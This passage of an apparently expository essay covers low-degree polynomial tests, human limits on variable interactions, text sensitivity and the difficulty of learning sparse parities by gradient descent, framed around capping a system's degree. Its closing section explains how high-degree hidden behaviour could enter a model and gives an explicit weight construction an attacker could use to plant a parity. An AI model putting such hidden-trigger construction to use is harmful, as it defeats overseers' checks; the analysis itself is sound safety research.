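The degree-3 test is better for large cliques and worse for small ones, and larger patterns continue this trend. A product over a pattern of v people averages zero unless all v are in the clique, which happens with probability about (k/n)^v. When we add up all copies of one pattern, the squared shift, measured in standard deviations, is at most about (k²/n)^v. If k is below √n, each extra person in the pattern lowers this bound.

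The number of different patterns can make up for the loss, since v people have v(v - 1)/2 pairs and therefore 2^(v(v - 1)/2) possible patterns. For cliques well below √n, this growth overtakes the loss only once v is of order log n, and patterns of that size typically contain on the order of (log n)² pairs. *Algorithmic Contiguity from Low-Degree Heuristic II* (2026) cites the exact result that, for clique sizes far above log n and far below √n, polynomials of degree D fail if and only if D grows more slowly than (log n)². This fits what is known about algorithms, because a brute-force search for a small clique takes about n^(log n) time, which is more than polynomial.

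### Why the degree is about log n

Many of the best algorithms for finding hidden structure compute the largest eigenvalue of a matrix, which measures how strongly the matrix stretches vectors along its main direction. In the clique problem, the matrix has a row and a column for each person, and the entry where two people meet is the bit for that pair. A planted clique much larger than √n creates a direction that the matrix stretches unusually far.

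Power iteration finds this direction by repeatedly multiplying a random vector by the matrix. Each multiplication raises the degree in the matrix entries by one. About 1/n of the starting vector's squared length lies in the right direction. If the matrix stretches that direction 10% more than any other, each multiplication increases the ratio of the squared length in that direction to the squared length in all the others by a factor of at least 1.21. The ratio reaches 1 within about 48 multiplications for n = 10,000 and about 97 for n = 100 million, so the required degree grows in proportion to log n.

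This is why researchers take failure at degrees somewhat above log n as evidence that no polynomial-time algorithm will work. *Rigorous Implications of the Low-Degree Heuristic* (Hsieh, Kane and colleagues, 2026) lists problems where this prediction matches where the best known algorithms fail. The problems include finding planted cliques, hidden groups of densely connected nodes, and signals in noisy matrices.

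A tester could still detect differences between scores of this degree. By the 2^-d fact, if two scores of degree log₂ N on N bits differ anywhere, they differ on at least a 1/N share of all strings. For a million-bit input, the degree is about 20 and the share is at least about one in a million, which is still feasible to test. If the degree is C times larger, the guaranteed share falls to N^-C, which is far larger than an exponentially small share but quickly becomes impractical to test as C grows.

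### Where low-degree predictions fail

Samuel Hopkins turned the hypothesis into a precise conjecture in his 2018 PhD thesis. In its main form, the null data are uniformly random bits, and the planted distribution stays the same if we relabel the n items, such as the people in a network. Noise replaces a fixed share of the planted data, chosen at random, with fresh random bits. Hopkins conjectured that if the advantage stays bounded up to degree (log n)^(1+c) for some positive c, no polynomial-time test can tell the noisy planted data from the null data with a success rate that approaches 100%. Several later papers used a stronger form that also covers slower algorithms. Under it, if polynomials of degree D fail, so does every test that runs in time up to about n^D, ignoring factors of log n in the exponent.

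The noise condition is needed because of Gaussian elimination, the schoolbook method of solving simultaneous equations. Suppose each equation gives the parity of a random subset of n unknown bits, and the task is to distinguish equations that share a solution from equations with random answers. Buhai, Hsieh and colleagues (2025), in *The Quasi-Polynomial Low-Degree Conjecture is False*, note that polynomials have zero advantage on this task up to a degree proportional to n. Gaussian elimination still solves it in polynomial time, by combining equations until all the unknowns cancel and checking whether the remaining answer is consistent.

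A little noise breaks this method. With 1,000 unknowns, such a combination typically involves about 500 equations. If 1% of the answers are wrong, the combined answer has a correlation of 0.98^500, or about 0.00004, with the correct one. The correlation shrinks as it did in the noise calculation, with equations in place of bits.

Lattice-reduction methods, such as the LLL algorithm, are similarly fragile. They look for small whole-number relations among numbers known to many digits. They can solve some problems where low-degree polynomials fail, but Buhai and colleagues point out that even a vanishing amount of noise makes them fail.

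These two exceptions share exact algebraic structure that slight noise destroys, so it seemed plausible that low-degree polynomials were as good as any efficient method on noisy data. But error-correcting codes have algebraic structure designed to survive noise. *Counterexamples to the Low-Degree Conjecture* (Holmgren and Wein, 2020) uses such codes to show that the conjecture needs its symmetry condition. In a suitable code, any small set of positions in a random codeword looks like fair coin tosses, so low-degree polynomials cannot distinguish the codeword from random bits. A decoder that knows the code can still correct the errors and recognise that the string is close to a codeword. Relabelling the items at random was supposed to prevent this by hiding which position is which.

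Buhai and colleagues found a code that also withstands the relabelling. For every fixed noise rate ε, they construct random networks that meet all of Hopkins's conditions and have zero advantage up to degree n^(1-O(ε)), which is close to n when ε is small. Yet a test running in time n^(O(log n)) detects the structure despite the noise. The test tries every way of choosing and ordering the roughly log n rows that hold the key to the hidden code. For each choice, it runs an existing decoder for Reed–Solomon codes, which store data as the values of a polynomial over a finite set of numbers.

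This refutes the stronger conjecture about running times, which predicts that when polynomials of degree close to n fail, even tests much slower than this one should fail. It leaves the main form of Hopkins's conjecture open, because the test's running time, n^(log n), is more than polynomial.

*The Polynomial-Time Low-Degree Conjecture is False* (Mao, 2026) closes that gap. For every integer r ≥ 3, Mao constructs symmetric random networks in which any set of edges of size up to order (log n)^(r-1) is distributed exactly like fair coin tosses. The advantage is therefore zero up to that degree. A test whose running time is proportional to the input size still detects the structure if the noise rate is below a small constant.

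Mao's test makes Gaussian elimination robust by applying it to short columns. It picks on the order of log n anchor vertices and about √n other vertices. For each of the others, it forms a column listing that vertex's links to the anchors. The test then extends each column with products of its own entries and checks whether the extended columns are linearly independent. They almost always are in a purely random network. In the planted network, the entries come from low-degree polynomials over the two-element field, where 1 + 1 = 0. The products of these polynomials span only a small space, so the columns must be dependent.

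Because the original columns are short, noise leaves many of them unchanged. If each column has 100 entries and noise replaces 1% of entries at random, about 37% of columns remain unchanged. Those columns stay dependent whatever happens to the damaged ones. So although the 2025 and 2026 refutations are algebraic, like Gaussian elimination on exact equations, they do not require noise-free data.

The known exceptions are not all algebraic. In *Low-Degree Method Fails to Predict Robust Subspace Recovery*, Jia and Vijayaraghavan (2026) study a version of the well-known statistical problem of finding a lower-dimensional subspace that contains many of the data points when the rest are outliers. They give a polynomial-time algorithm that tolerates noise, although low-degree polynomials fail up to a degree that grows as a power of n. The algorithm relies on anti-concentration, meaning that a distribution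 puts little probability near any one value. This exception matters more for a capped system than a purpose-built code does, because data with outliers are common. Wein also notes that researchers have explored the framework less thoroughly for heavy-tailed noise, in which extreme values are frequent.

In one setting, the failure of low-degree polynomials rules out every other method. Hsieh and colleagues consider planted distributions over lists of bits whose order carries no information, such as anonymous votes, with independent and identically distributed bits as the null. If polynomials of degree up to a suitable multiple of log n cannot tell the two apart, then after noise is added no test can do so reliably, however long it runs. This is because the low-degree terms agree by assumption and noise suppresses the high-degree ones. Structure can be harder to detect in networks, because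 the links can form complicated patterns even when the labels carry no information.

The failure of low-degree methods is therefore evidence, but not proof, that a noisy problem is hard. Mao suggests that a repaired conjecture would have to exclude algebraic structure that an efficient test can still detect after noise. How to state such a condition is an open problem. How much a capped system loses depends on how often useful data have this kind of structure. Some data have it by design, such as QR codes, which use Reed–Solomon codes so that a phone can read a smudged label.

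### Inputs that arrive without noise

The noise argument does not apply to text, code and mathematics when a system receives them exactly. A language model receives every character of a program as it appears in the file, so ρ = 1 and ρ^(2k) = 1 for every k. A product of fifty bits can then be as informative as a single bit. Occasional errors hardly change this, since at ρ = 0.999 the readings still explain about 90% of the variance of such a product.

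Exact text can still describe uncertain facts. A doctor reading a patient's notes sees every word correctly, but the patient may have misremembered the symptoms. Weighing the symptoms is then a noisy inference, and high-degree terms in the symptoms add little. The doctor must still read the words exactly, because "no chest pain" and "now chest pain" differ by one letter. Checking a proof may involve no uncertain facts, and a single wrong symbol can invalidate the whole proof.

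## Human concept learning and language as test cases

People are competent at many kinds of tasks, so the number of inputs they combine at once is evidence about what degree of interaction useful cognition requires. Psychologists have studied this number by teaching people categories with known rules and by asking them to interpret interactions among variables. Computational linguists have measured a similar quantity in sentences.

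### Six ways to sort eight objects

Roger Shepard, Carl Hovland and Herbert Jenkins (1961) used objects with three two-valued features, such as colour, shape and size. There are eight such objects, and 70 ways to put four of them in category A and four in category B. If we ignore which feature plays which part in the rule, and which of its values counts as 1, only six types remain. Participants sort the objects one at a time and find out after each guess whether they were right, and the experimenters count the errors. The Fourier weights of the six types are:

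| Type | What decides the category | Degree 1 | Degree 2 | Degree 3 | Average degree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | Colour | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| II | Parity of colour and shape | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| III | Colour for one size, shape for the other | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 3/2 |
| IV | Majority of the three features | 3/4 | 0 | 1/4 | 3/2 |
| V | Colour, but reversed for one combination of shape and size | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 2 |
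| VI | Parity of all three features | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 |

Type I was the easiest to learn, followed by Type II. Types III, IV and V were about equally hard, and Type VI was the hardest. To learn Type VI, people have to track all three features or memorise the eight objects.

Later experiments changed the middle of this order, but parity remained the hardest to learn. *Complexity Measures and Concept Learning* (Pape, Kurtz and Sayama, 2014) reports that the original order appears only when adults sort objects whose features are easy to tell apart. Even then, experiments by Kurtz and others found Type II no easier than Types III to V unless the instructions encouraged people to look for rules. Some participants learned Type II very fast and others quite slowly.

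In other settings the order from easiest to hardest is I, IV, III, V, II, VI. Adults show this order when the features are hard to separate, as with the hue, brightness and saturation of a colour. Four rhesus monkeys also found Type II harder than Types III to V. Children aged 3, 5 and 8 found Type II harder than Types III and IV, but they did not attempt Types V and VI.

Average degree matches this second order, except that it ties III with IV and II with V. Exact degree does not match it, because majority is easier than Type II despite having a higher exact degree (3 versus 2). With only six types, this is weak evidence, but it suggests that learners struggle when most of the weight is at high degree and cope well when a high-degree term only adjusts the answer.

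Pape and colleagues explain the two orders with a measure of how uncertain the category remains once a learner knows some of the features. In Type II, knowing colour and shape leaves no uncertainty, while knowing either of the other two pairs leaves one bit. The task is therefore easy for a learner who can pick the best pair, but the average uncertainty over the three pairs is two-thirds of a bit. Using the best choice of features reproduces the first order and explains 83% of the variation in error rates across the six types. Using the average reproduces the second order and explains 97% of the variation in the matching data.

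### Formula length and interaction order

Feldman (2000), in *Minimization of Boolean complexity in human concept learning*, proposed that a category is hard to learn if its shortest logical description is long. He measured length by counting how many times features appear in the description. Type II, for example, has length 4 because its shortest description is "colour and shape, or not colour and not shape". The lengths for the six types are 1, 4, 6, 6, 6 and 10, which matches the original order of difficulty.

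He then tested 41 types of category with three or four features on 215 participants. They saw every member and non-member of an invented species of amoeba for 10 to 20 seconds, then classified the amoebas one by one. Accuracy fell as the formula grew longer, and was higher when the species had fewer members than non-members. Together these two factors explained about half of the variance. In his commentary *The logic of human learning*, Chater (2000) called this an important result in a restricted domain and asked how far it would generalise.

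A category with a short formula can still have high degree. The formula for "large red squares" needs only three feature mentions, but it is an AND of three features, so it has degree 3, the maximum for three features. Three-feature parity has the same degree, but its formula needs ten mentions. If high exact degree alone made categories hard for people to learn, both would be hard, but people learn simple conjunctions from a few examples.

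Feldman later developed a measure closer to degree, and Aitkin and Feldman (2006) tested it in *Subjective Complexity of Categories Defined over Three-Valued Features*. The measure breaks a category into rules such as "if it is red, it is not a square". The degree of a rule is the number of conditions before the "not", so this one has degree 1 although it involves two features. Counting the rules at each degree gives a spectrum that shows how much of the category simple rules can describe. The total complexity weights each rule by the number of features it mentions.

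This method requires an object to satisfy all the rules at once, whereas the Fourier expansion adds its terms. Combining many small rules in this way can produce a function of high Fourier degree. For example, "large red squares" combines three one-feature rules into a function of degree three.

Fourteen students learned to categorise nine objects, each combining one of three colours with one of three shapes. Their accuracy fell as the categories became more complex, but complexity explained only 6% of the variance when the objects were split into groups of three and six, and 11% when they were split into groups of four and five. The analysis used each student's own scores, so differences between students account for some of the unexplained variance. Even so, the results only weakly support the idea that interaction order determines how hard a category is to learn.

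### Interpreting interactions among variables

In the category experiments, a participant can memorise the objects without working out how the features interact. Halford, Baker and colleagues (2005), in *How many variables can humans process?*, tested people's understanding of interactions more directly by asking them to interpret graphs. For example, if a drug's benefit over a placebo is larger for women than for men, that is a two-way interaction between treatment and sex. If only older patients show this difference, it is a three-way interaction that also involves age. When every variable has two values, the size of a k-way interaction is the Fourier coefficient on the product of those k variables, up to a constant factor.

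The researchers chose this task because it is hard to split into smaller parts. Accuracy and speed fell significantly from three-way to four-way interactions, and performance on a five-way interaction was no better than chance. A summary quoted in *You can handle four variables at a time* (2005) describes the participants as academics used to interpreting such data, so lack of practice probably doesn't explain these results.

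In a statement about the study, the University of Queensland (2005) warned that an overloaded worker may simplify a task and so make the wrong decision. Such a worker ignores the highest-order interaction and keeps the rest, much as in a low-degree approximation.

Research on memory has found a similar limit. *The Magical Mystery Four* puts the central store of working memory at three to five meaningful items for young adults. But each item can contain a great deal. Boing Boing's *How many variables can humans process?* (2005) gives the example of a baker who thinks "add all the eggs" instead of keeping track of each egg.

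### How sensitive language tasks are

Language tests ordinary competence better than invented amoebas do. *Sensitivity as a Complexity Measure for Sequence Classification Tasks* (Hahn, Jurafsky and Futrell, 2021) estimates how many separate parts of a text could each change its label. Its measure is a version of block sensitivity that gives likely changes more weight than unlikely ones.

Hahn and colleagues compute block sensitivity by dividing a text into non-overlapping groups of words. A language model replaces one group at a time with alternatives that fit the rest of the text, and a second model labels each new version from -1 to +1. The variance of these labels is the group's sensitivity. The text's block sensitivity is the largest sum of group sensitivities that any division can give. Checking every group would take too long, so the researchers mainly tried runs of up to eight neighbouring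 tokens and combinations of larger segments. Their figures are therefore probably somewhat low.

The film review "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" scores 0.93. If we hide one adjective, the others make a positive replacement very likely, so changing a single adjective has almost no effect. "A painfully funny ode to bad behavior" scores 1.88, because any of three separate changes could make it negative.

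If words were independent, summing the sensitivities of single words and averaging over texts would give the task's average degree, counted in words and weighted by Fourier weight. The block version is always at least as large. Words in real text depend on one another, so the scores are only a rough guide to degree.

Among 15 tasks, sensitivity was low, mostly below three, for classifying short texts as positive or negative, or as subjective or objective. Average sensitivity was highest for three tasks that need some reasoning: deciding whether one passage implies another (RTE), whether two sentences mean the same thing (MRPC), and which noun a pronoun refers to (WSC). In one RTE example, a passage about Steve Jobs resigning from Apple implies that he worked there, and a change in any of five places could break the implication.

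Simple models tended to do worse on tasks with higher sensitivity. Hahn and colleagues measured how much each model reduced errors compared with always guessing the most common label. The correlation between sensitivity and this improvement was -0.71 for a model that averages word vectors and -0.82 for an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads words in order. It was only -0.05 for RoBERTa, a transformer pretrained on a large amount of text.

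A mathematical bound explains the result for word averaging. If a model averages features that each cover k neighbouring words and then applies a smooth function, its block sensitivity is at most a constant times k², however long the text is. LSTMs can represent functions of any sensitivity but have trouble learning highly sensitive ones. Hahn and colleagues trained LSTMs on random functions of 7, 10 and 15 bits, each with all its Fourier weight within three neighbouring degrees. The networks learned the low-degree functions quickly, but after 100,000 training steps they had barely improved on chance for the high-degree ones.

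RoBERTa also supplied the labels for many of the sensitivity estimates, so a high score could have meant only that RoBERTa mislabeled the altered texts. To check, the researchers asked people to label those texts. Sensitivity computed from these labels correlated with the original estimates at 0.85 for film reviews and 0.91 for RTE. The RTE scores fell but were still about 1.3 higher than those for film reviews. In a second experiment, 30 people looked for separate ways to reverse a label by rewriting words and found more of them in RTE.

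These low numbers fit the idea that much language understanding is low-degree on average. But the texts were short, and on the harder tasks sensitivity kept rising with sentence length, while on the simple classification tasks it levelled off. The contract in which any of 5,000 sentences could reverse the verdict would have far higher sensitivity if such changes were likely. Because the measure averages over plausible text, a rare trigger would not noticeably affect it.

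### From human limits to useful cognition

People in these experiments manage with interactions among about four variables, but those variables are features they have already perceived, so the results do not show that useful cognition must be low-degree. By the time a participant notices that an amoeba has two nuclei, the visual system has turned signals from millions of receptor cells into one feature, and the experiments measure only what happens afterwards. The features that perception supplies also affect how hard a task is. Type II has the same degree in its features whether they are colour and shape or hue and brightness, but it is relatively harder with hue and brightness, which people cannot easily separate.

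The language results support the same conclusion. Hahn and colleagues conjecture that training on large amounts of text teaches a model useful high-sensitivity operations, so that a simple low-sensitivity classifier can complete the task. If so, the classifier's output could have low degree in the learned features even though the whole model has high degree in the words.

One argument for capping degree is that perceptual signals are noisy and redundant, so high-degree terms add little. This is plausible for recognising an amoeba but less so for reading, since readers reliably distinguish words that differ by one letter. The human experiments don't settle this, because none of them measured degree in the raw input.

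People also do much of their exact work with paper, notation and machines. Someone who can't make sense of a five-way interaction on a graph can easily calculate it with a pencil. If each variable has two values, the data consist of 32 averages. Subtracting those that differ only in the first variable leaves 16 differences. Repeating this for the other four variables leaves 8, 4, 2 and finally 1, which is the size of the interaction. The calculation takes 31 subtractions, each involving only two numbers. Even without a pencil, someone can go through twenty coins one at a time and say whether the number of heads is odd, which is a function of degree 20.

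The defender can accept all this, since a capped AI component could use external aids too. But human competence in science, accounting and engineering comes from people working with records and instruments, and that combined system can compute functions of very high degree. The human example therefore supports a cap on the component more than a cap on the whole system.

A system without a degree cap might also outperform people by finding the five-way interactions they miss. But a degree cap is a much weaker restriction than the human limit, because it restricts the size of each term but not the number of terms. With 1,000 inputs, there are about 41 billion groups of four. A degree-4 system could in principle give each group its own weight, while a person can consider only a few groups at a time. Such a system could beat people at many tasks and still lose to an uncapped system when the data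 are clean and the answer depends on larger groups. Human experience is a poor guide to how common those tasks are, because people rarely notice such patterns unaided.

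## What it costs to learn a sparse parity

Parity was the hardest rule for people to learn in the category experiments. It is also hard for gradient descent, which trains nearly all modern AI systems by repeatedly adjusting a network's weights to reduce its average error. If gradient descent cannot find high-degree terms, today's capable systems may already work without them, and a cap on degree would remove little of their capability.

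In the k-sparse parity problem, a learner sees random strings of n bits, where each bit is 1 or −1. Each string is labelled with the product of the bits at k fixed positions, and the learner has to work out which positions those are. *Pareto Frontiers in Neural Feature Learning* (Edelman, Goel and colleagues, 2023) compares this to a light controlled by k of n switches, where flipping any one of the k toggles the light.

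### Few examples, many candidates

For n = 100 and k = 10, there are about 1.7 × 10^13 possible subsets, so identifying the right one takes about 44 bits. Each label carries at most one bit, so the learner needs at least 44 examples. A few more are enough, because a wrong subset predicts each label correctly only half the time. After 51 examples, the expected number of wrong subsets that still fit is below 0.01.

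The difficulty is finding the subset of input bits that fits the data. If the parity depends on k = 10 of 100 bits, a computer that checked a billion subsets per second would need about five hours to try them all. With k = 20, the information needed to identify the subset rises only from 44 to 69 bits, but the same search would take about 17,000 years.

### Why a nearly right guess scores nothing

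A learner can test a guessed subset by multiplying its parity by the label and averaging the result over many examples. Bits in both the guess and the secret subset appear twice and cancel, leaving only the bits that are in one but not the other. If the guess is exactly right, every bit cancels and the average is 1. Otherwise the average is 0, because a product of random bits is as often -1 as +1. A guess with nine of the ten bits right therefore scores the same as a guess with none.

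The lack of correlation between parities limits any statistical query algorithm, a learner that sees only noisy averages over the data. In each query, the learner submits a function of the input and the label, with values between -1 and 1, and receives the function's average to within an error of τ. *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022) bounds the number of queries needed in a four-step argument.

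1. The label y takes only two values, so we can write any query as a(x) + b(x)y, where a and b depend only on the input.
2. The average of a(x) is the same for every secret subset. The average of b(x)y is the Fourier coefficient of b on the secret subset.
3. The values of b lie between -1 and 1, so its squared coefficients add up to at most 1. At most 1/τ² subsets can therefore have a coefficient larger than τ.
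4. For every other subset, the average of a(x) is an acceptable answer. The learner then finds out only that the secret subset is not among those 1/τ².

Each query rules out at most 1/τ² candidate subsets, so for fixed k, T queries can succeed only if T/τ² is at least of order n^k. With τ = 0.01, a query rules out at most 10,000 subsets, so the problem with n = 100 and k = 10 takes at least about 1.7 billion queries.

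### From queries to gradient descent

At each step, gradient descent computes an average for each weight that measures how the error would change if that weight changed. Each average is a statistical query. With squared error, the only part of this average that depends on the secret subset is the average of the label times the derivative of the network's output. This is again a Fourier coefficient, and it is tiny for nearly all subsets. If noise hides it, the weights change as they would if every label were zero.

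Edelman and colleagues turn this into a bound involving the number of weights r, the number of steps T, the precision τ and the probability of success δ. If rT/(τ²δ) is at most half the number of subsets, then there is some secret subset that, with probability at least 1 - δ, does not affect the training run. The proof assumes that the output's derivatives are bounded and that the noise can take the worst possible value within ±τ. Averaging about 1/τ² examples per step gives a precision of τ, up to logarithmic factors.

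The table applies this to a network with a million weights, a precision of 0.01 and a success probability of 10%.

| Inputs n | Secret bits k | Possible subsets | Information needed | Steps for which the bound guarantees failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3 | 161,700 | 17 bits | None |
| 100 | 10 | 1.7 × 10^13 | 44 bits | 86 |
| 100 | 20 | 5.4 × 10^20 | 69 bits | 2.7 billion |
| 1,000 | 10 | 2.6 × 10^23 | 78 bits | 1.3 trillion |

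A large network makes enough queries at once to meet the bound when k is very small, but the number required soon becomes impractically large as k and n grow.

Other high-degree functions are hard to learn for a similar reason. *An initial alignment between neural network and target is needed* (Abbe, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2022) shows that functions with almost no correlation with any neuron in a randomly initialised network have nearly all their Fourier weight at high degree. Noisy gradient descent on a fully connected network cannot learn these functions in polynomial time once they are padded with enough irrelevant inputs.

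### An escape that noise closes

A learner that uses individual examples can avoid the bound. Each of the n bits has an unknown that equals 1 if the bit is secret and 0 if not, and each example gives the parity of some of these unknowns. For n = 100, about 110 examples almost certainly determine which bits are secret, and Gaussian elimination finds them in roughly a million operations for any k. Ordinary gradient descent cannot use this method because it averages the examples instead of combining them exactly.

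Elimination fails when some labels are wrong, but with 100 inputs the learner could still pick 100 independent examples, solve them, test the answer on fresh data and try again if it fails. If 5% of labels are wrong, all 100 are correct about once in 170 attempts, which is practical. With 1,000 inputs, it would take about 2 × 10^22 attempts. Barak and colleagues report that researchers believe learning a sparse parity takes a number of steps that grows as n to a power proportional to k, even with very little noise. Michael Alekhnovich first conjectured this explicitly in 2003, and several cryptographic schemes rely on it.

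### The long plateau

In 2022, Barak and colleagues found that ordinary networks learn small sparse parities in a number of steps close to the theoretical minimum. They trained fifteen kinds of network, including two-layer networks with 10 to 1,000 neurons, single neurons with wave-shaped responses, and networks that multiply several weighted sums together. The inputs had 10, 20 or 30 bits, and a secret set of 2, 3 or 4 of them determined the parity. In every combination, with between 1 and 1,024 examples per step, at least one learning rate gave perfect accuracy within 100,000 steps in at least a fifth of the trials. A small transformer also succeeded, but only with at least 16 examples per step.

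In most of these runs, accuracy stayed near chance for a long time and then rose suddenly. Random guessing would sometimes succeed early, but the researchers saw no early successes in a million trials. This suggests that the sudden rise was not a lucky guess, although it looks like one.

The first gradient contains information about the secret bits. Suppose a single neuron gives every bit the same weight and outputs the total if it is positive, or zero otherwise. Apart from its sign, the gradient for each weight is the average of the label times that bit, counting only examples with a positive total. Multiplying the label by a secret bit cancels that bit and leaves a product of k - 1 bits, while multiplying it by any other bit gives a product of k + 1 bits. The gradient is therefore a Fourier coefficient of a function much like majority, whose coefficients shrink as the degree rises.

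With n = 31 and k = 4, the gradient has size 0.0025 for the secret bits and 0.0003 for the others. Measuring this difference reliably in a single step takes a few million examples, although 22 are enough in principle to identify the secret bits. In general, the number of examples needed for this measurement grows as n^(k-1), which is consistent with the statistical-query bound.

When each step uses fewer examples, the signal builds up over many steps. Barak and colleagues measured the largest change in any weight and found steady progress during the plateau. They also analysed an idealised network that multiplies k weighted sums, with one secret bit in each. The weight on each secret bit grows at a rate equal to the product of the other k - 1 secret-bit weights. If all k weights equal w, each grows at the rate w^(k-1). For k = 4, the first tenfold growth takes 99 times as long as all later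 growth, so accuracy appears to jump even though the weights grow throughout.

Later experiments used problems of about the same difficulty. *Egalitarian Gradient Descent* (2025), for example, tests 2 secret bits among 400, 3 among 100 and 4 among 50. Each problem has between 80,000 and 230,000 possible subsets, so direct evidence of success is still limited to very small k.

### Trading width for data

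Edelman and colleagues also showed that a wider network can learn from fewer examples. If each neuron initially connects to only a few inputs, some neurons will happen to connect to all the secret bits, which leaves fewer inputs to search. For n = 100 and k = 4, a neuron with 20 random connections includes all four secret bits about once in 800 times. According to their formulas, reducing the connections from 100 to 20 requires a network about 625 times as wide but cuts the number of examples by a factor of 125. Wide networks with few initial connections also did better on 16 practical classification tasks with tabular data, and sometimes outperformed tuned random forests, which combine many decision trees. This suggests that some useful problems also depend on finding a few inputs among many.

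*Matching the Statistical Query Lower Bound for k-Sparse Parity Problems* (Kou, Gu and colleagues, 2024) describes a training method that changes each weight by a fixed amount in the direction of the gradient and ignores gradients below a threshold. It needs about n^(k-1) examples, compared with n^(k+1) in the corresponding theorem by Barak and colleagues. This matches the theoretical minimum up to logarithmic factors, so better training methods of this kind cannot avoid the rapid growth in examples. For k = 10, doubling the number of inputs still multiplies the required number of examples by about 512.

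Finding a parity takes far more resources than storing it. Singh, De Llanza and Buckley (2026), in *Representation Complexity Along Learning Trajectories*, point out that a network can represent a known parity of k of the n inputs with a number of neurons proportional to k. To discover the parity in their model of training, the number of examples multiplied by the number of substantially different response patterns among the network's neurons at the start must be about n^(k-1). A network may therefore need to be much more complex during learning than afterwards.

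The type of network matters too. *Sometimes less is more* (Paren, 2026) compared fully connected networks with small transformers on parities of about half the input bits. Wrong labels hurt the transformers less, but the transformers did poorly on large parities even with plenty of data, while the fully connected networks kept improving as the data grew. With a fixed number of training steps, giving a transformer more distinct examples could lower its accuracy because it learned more slowly. The comparison does not isolate the effect of architecture, since the transformers had about 35 times as many weights and used different training settings. The next section explains a further difficulty transformers have with parity over the whole input.

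### Staircases

The bound applies to parities that stand alone, but many functions also have lower-degree terms that lead up to the high-degree ones. For example, x₁x₂x₃ and x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ both have degree 3 and depend on the same three bits, hidden among 100.

For x₁x₂x₃ alone, no single bit or pair of bits correlates with the label. A learner that tests products one at a time may have to try all 161,700 triples. For the second function, it can find the bits in order:

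1. It averages the label times each of the 100 bits. Only x₁ gives 1, and the rest give 0.
2. It averages the label times x₁ times each of the other 99 bits. Only x₂ gives 1.
3. It averages the label times x₁x₂ times each of the remaining 98 bits. Only x₃ gives 1.

Finding x₁, x₂ and x₃ one at a time takes 297 averages. Gradient descent can find them in the same order without being programmed to. Once a neuron has a large weight on x₁, its sensitivity to the other inputs depends on x₁. The gradient for each other weight then includes the average of the label times x₁ times that input, which is nonzero only for x₂. The weight on x₂ grows and makes x₃ detectable in the same way.

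*The merged-staircase property* (Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz, 2022) proves that a two-layer network can learn the second function from a number of examples proportional to n, but cannot learn x₁x₂x₃ alone at that rate. The paper's condition for learning at that rate is that the function's terms can be listed in an order where each adds at most one new bit. This condition is necessary in the paper's setting, and sufficient except for a negligible set of coefficients.

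Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023) extend this to terms that add several new bits at once in *SGD learning on neural networks*. They define a function's leap as the largest number of new bits that any term adds, when the terms are ordered to make that number as small as possible. They conjecture that, except for a negligible set of coefficients, the number of training steps depends on the leap rather than the degree, and they prove a version of this for certain functions of normally distributed inputs.

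| Terms in the function | Degree | Leap | Conjectured steps, up to logarithmic factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁, x₁x₂, x₁x₂x₃ | 3 | 1 | n |
| x₁, x₂, x₃, x₄, x₁x₂x₃x₄ | 4 | 1 | n |
| x₁, x₁x₂x₃ | 3 | 2 | n |
| x₁x₂x₃ | 3 | 3 | n² |
| x₁x₂x₃x₄ | 4 | 4 | n³ |

In the second row, the degree jumps from 1 to 4, but the network has already learned which bits matter from the single-bit terms. A staircase can therefore skip degrees as long as it introduces the bits gradually.

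In another experiment, a network of 300 neurons learned a function of 100 bits, with terms that combined 1, 5, 9 and 14 bits. Each term contained all the bits of the one before. The network learned the terms in order, with a plateau before each new one. If the 14-bit parity had been the only term, there would have been 4.4 × 10^16 possible subsets of bits to consider. Gradient descent found it here because the shorter terms had already identified nine of its bits.

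### If training cannot find them, do capable systems need them?

On an optimistic reading, these results mean that a cap on degree would remove little useful ability. For random inputs of 10,000 bits, the bound of Edelman and colleagues gives at least even odds that even a training run with a trillion weights, a million steps and ten million examples per step will fail on some isolated parity of eight bits. The same is true for larger parities. Developers train today's systems by gradient descent, so those systems probably do what they do well without isolated terms of much higher degree.

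Furman, Wäldchen and colleagues (2026) also argue, in *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness*, that practical tasks must have some structure that parity lacks. They study simplified networks that combine inputs through a tree of multiplications. Such a network can represent parity and, at least among solutions with the smallest possible weights, has no bad local minima (places where every small change increases the error, although a better solution exists elsewhere). Training can still stall where the error is almost flat. Near one half-learned solution to n-bit parity, moving a small distance r reduces the error by at most on the order of r^(n/2). For r = 0.1 and n = 40, that is about 10^-20.

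But the optimistic reading covers only isolated terms. A system might depend on high-degree terms that it learned by a staircase, and a cap on degree would remove those too. In x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃, each term accounts for a third of the variation, so a cap at degree 2 would lose a third. A system might also solve parity-like problems by a longer method that is easier to learn in stages, and that method could have high degree too.

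The bound also assumes uniformly random inputs, but natural data are not uniformly random. Suppose each bit is +1 95% of the time and k = 10. The average of the label times a secret bit is then 0.39, compared with 0.31 for any other bit, and several thousand examples are enough to distinguish the secret bits from the rest. A developer could use a curriculum that starts with such data and moves to uniform data later. Kou and colleagues cite a result that a curriculum lets gradient descent learn parities from a number of examples proportional to n, given a suitable mixture of sparse and dense inputs.

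### Why difficulty is no guarantee of absence

The same exceptions are a reason for caution about hidden behaviour, because a staircase, a curriculum or the choice of starting weights can put a high-degree term into a model without anyone intending it. The parity of 99 bits out of 100 has degree 99, but only 100 such parities exist, so the statistical-query bound hardly restricts learning them. *Learning High-Degree Parities* (2024) proves that gradient descent learns such almost-full parities perfectly if the initial weights are random choices of +1 and -1. With normally distributed initial weights, gradient descent with limited precision and one particular error measure cannot learn them.

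An attacker who can edit the weights doesn't need to learn anything. Kou and colleagues give an explicit network that computes the parity of k known bits. For k = 2, it uses the identity

(x₁ + x₂)² + (-x₁ - x₂)² - (x₁ - x₂)² - (-x₁ + x₂)² = 8x₁x₂.

Each square is one neuron, and the terms other than x₁x₂ cancel. Extending this to k bits takes 2^k neurons, but deeper networks need far fewer because they can combine two bits at a time.

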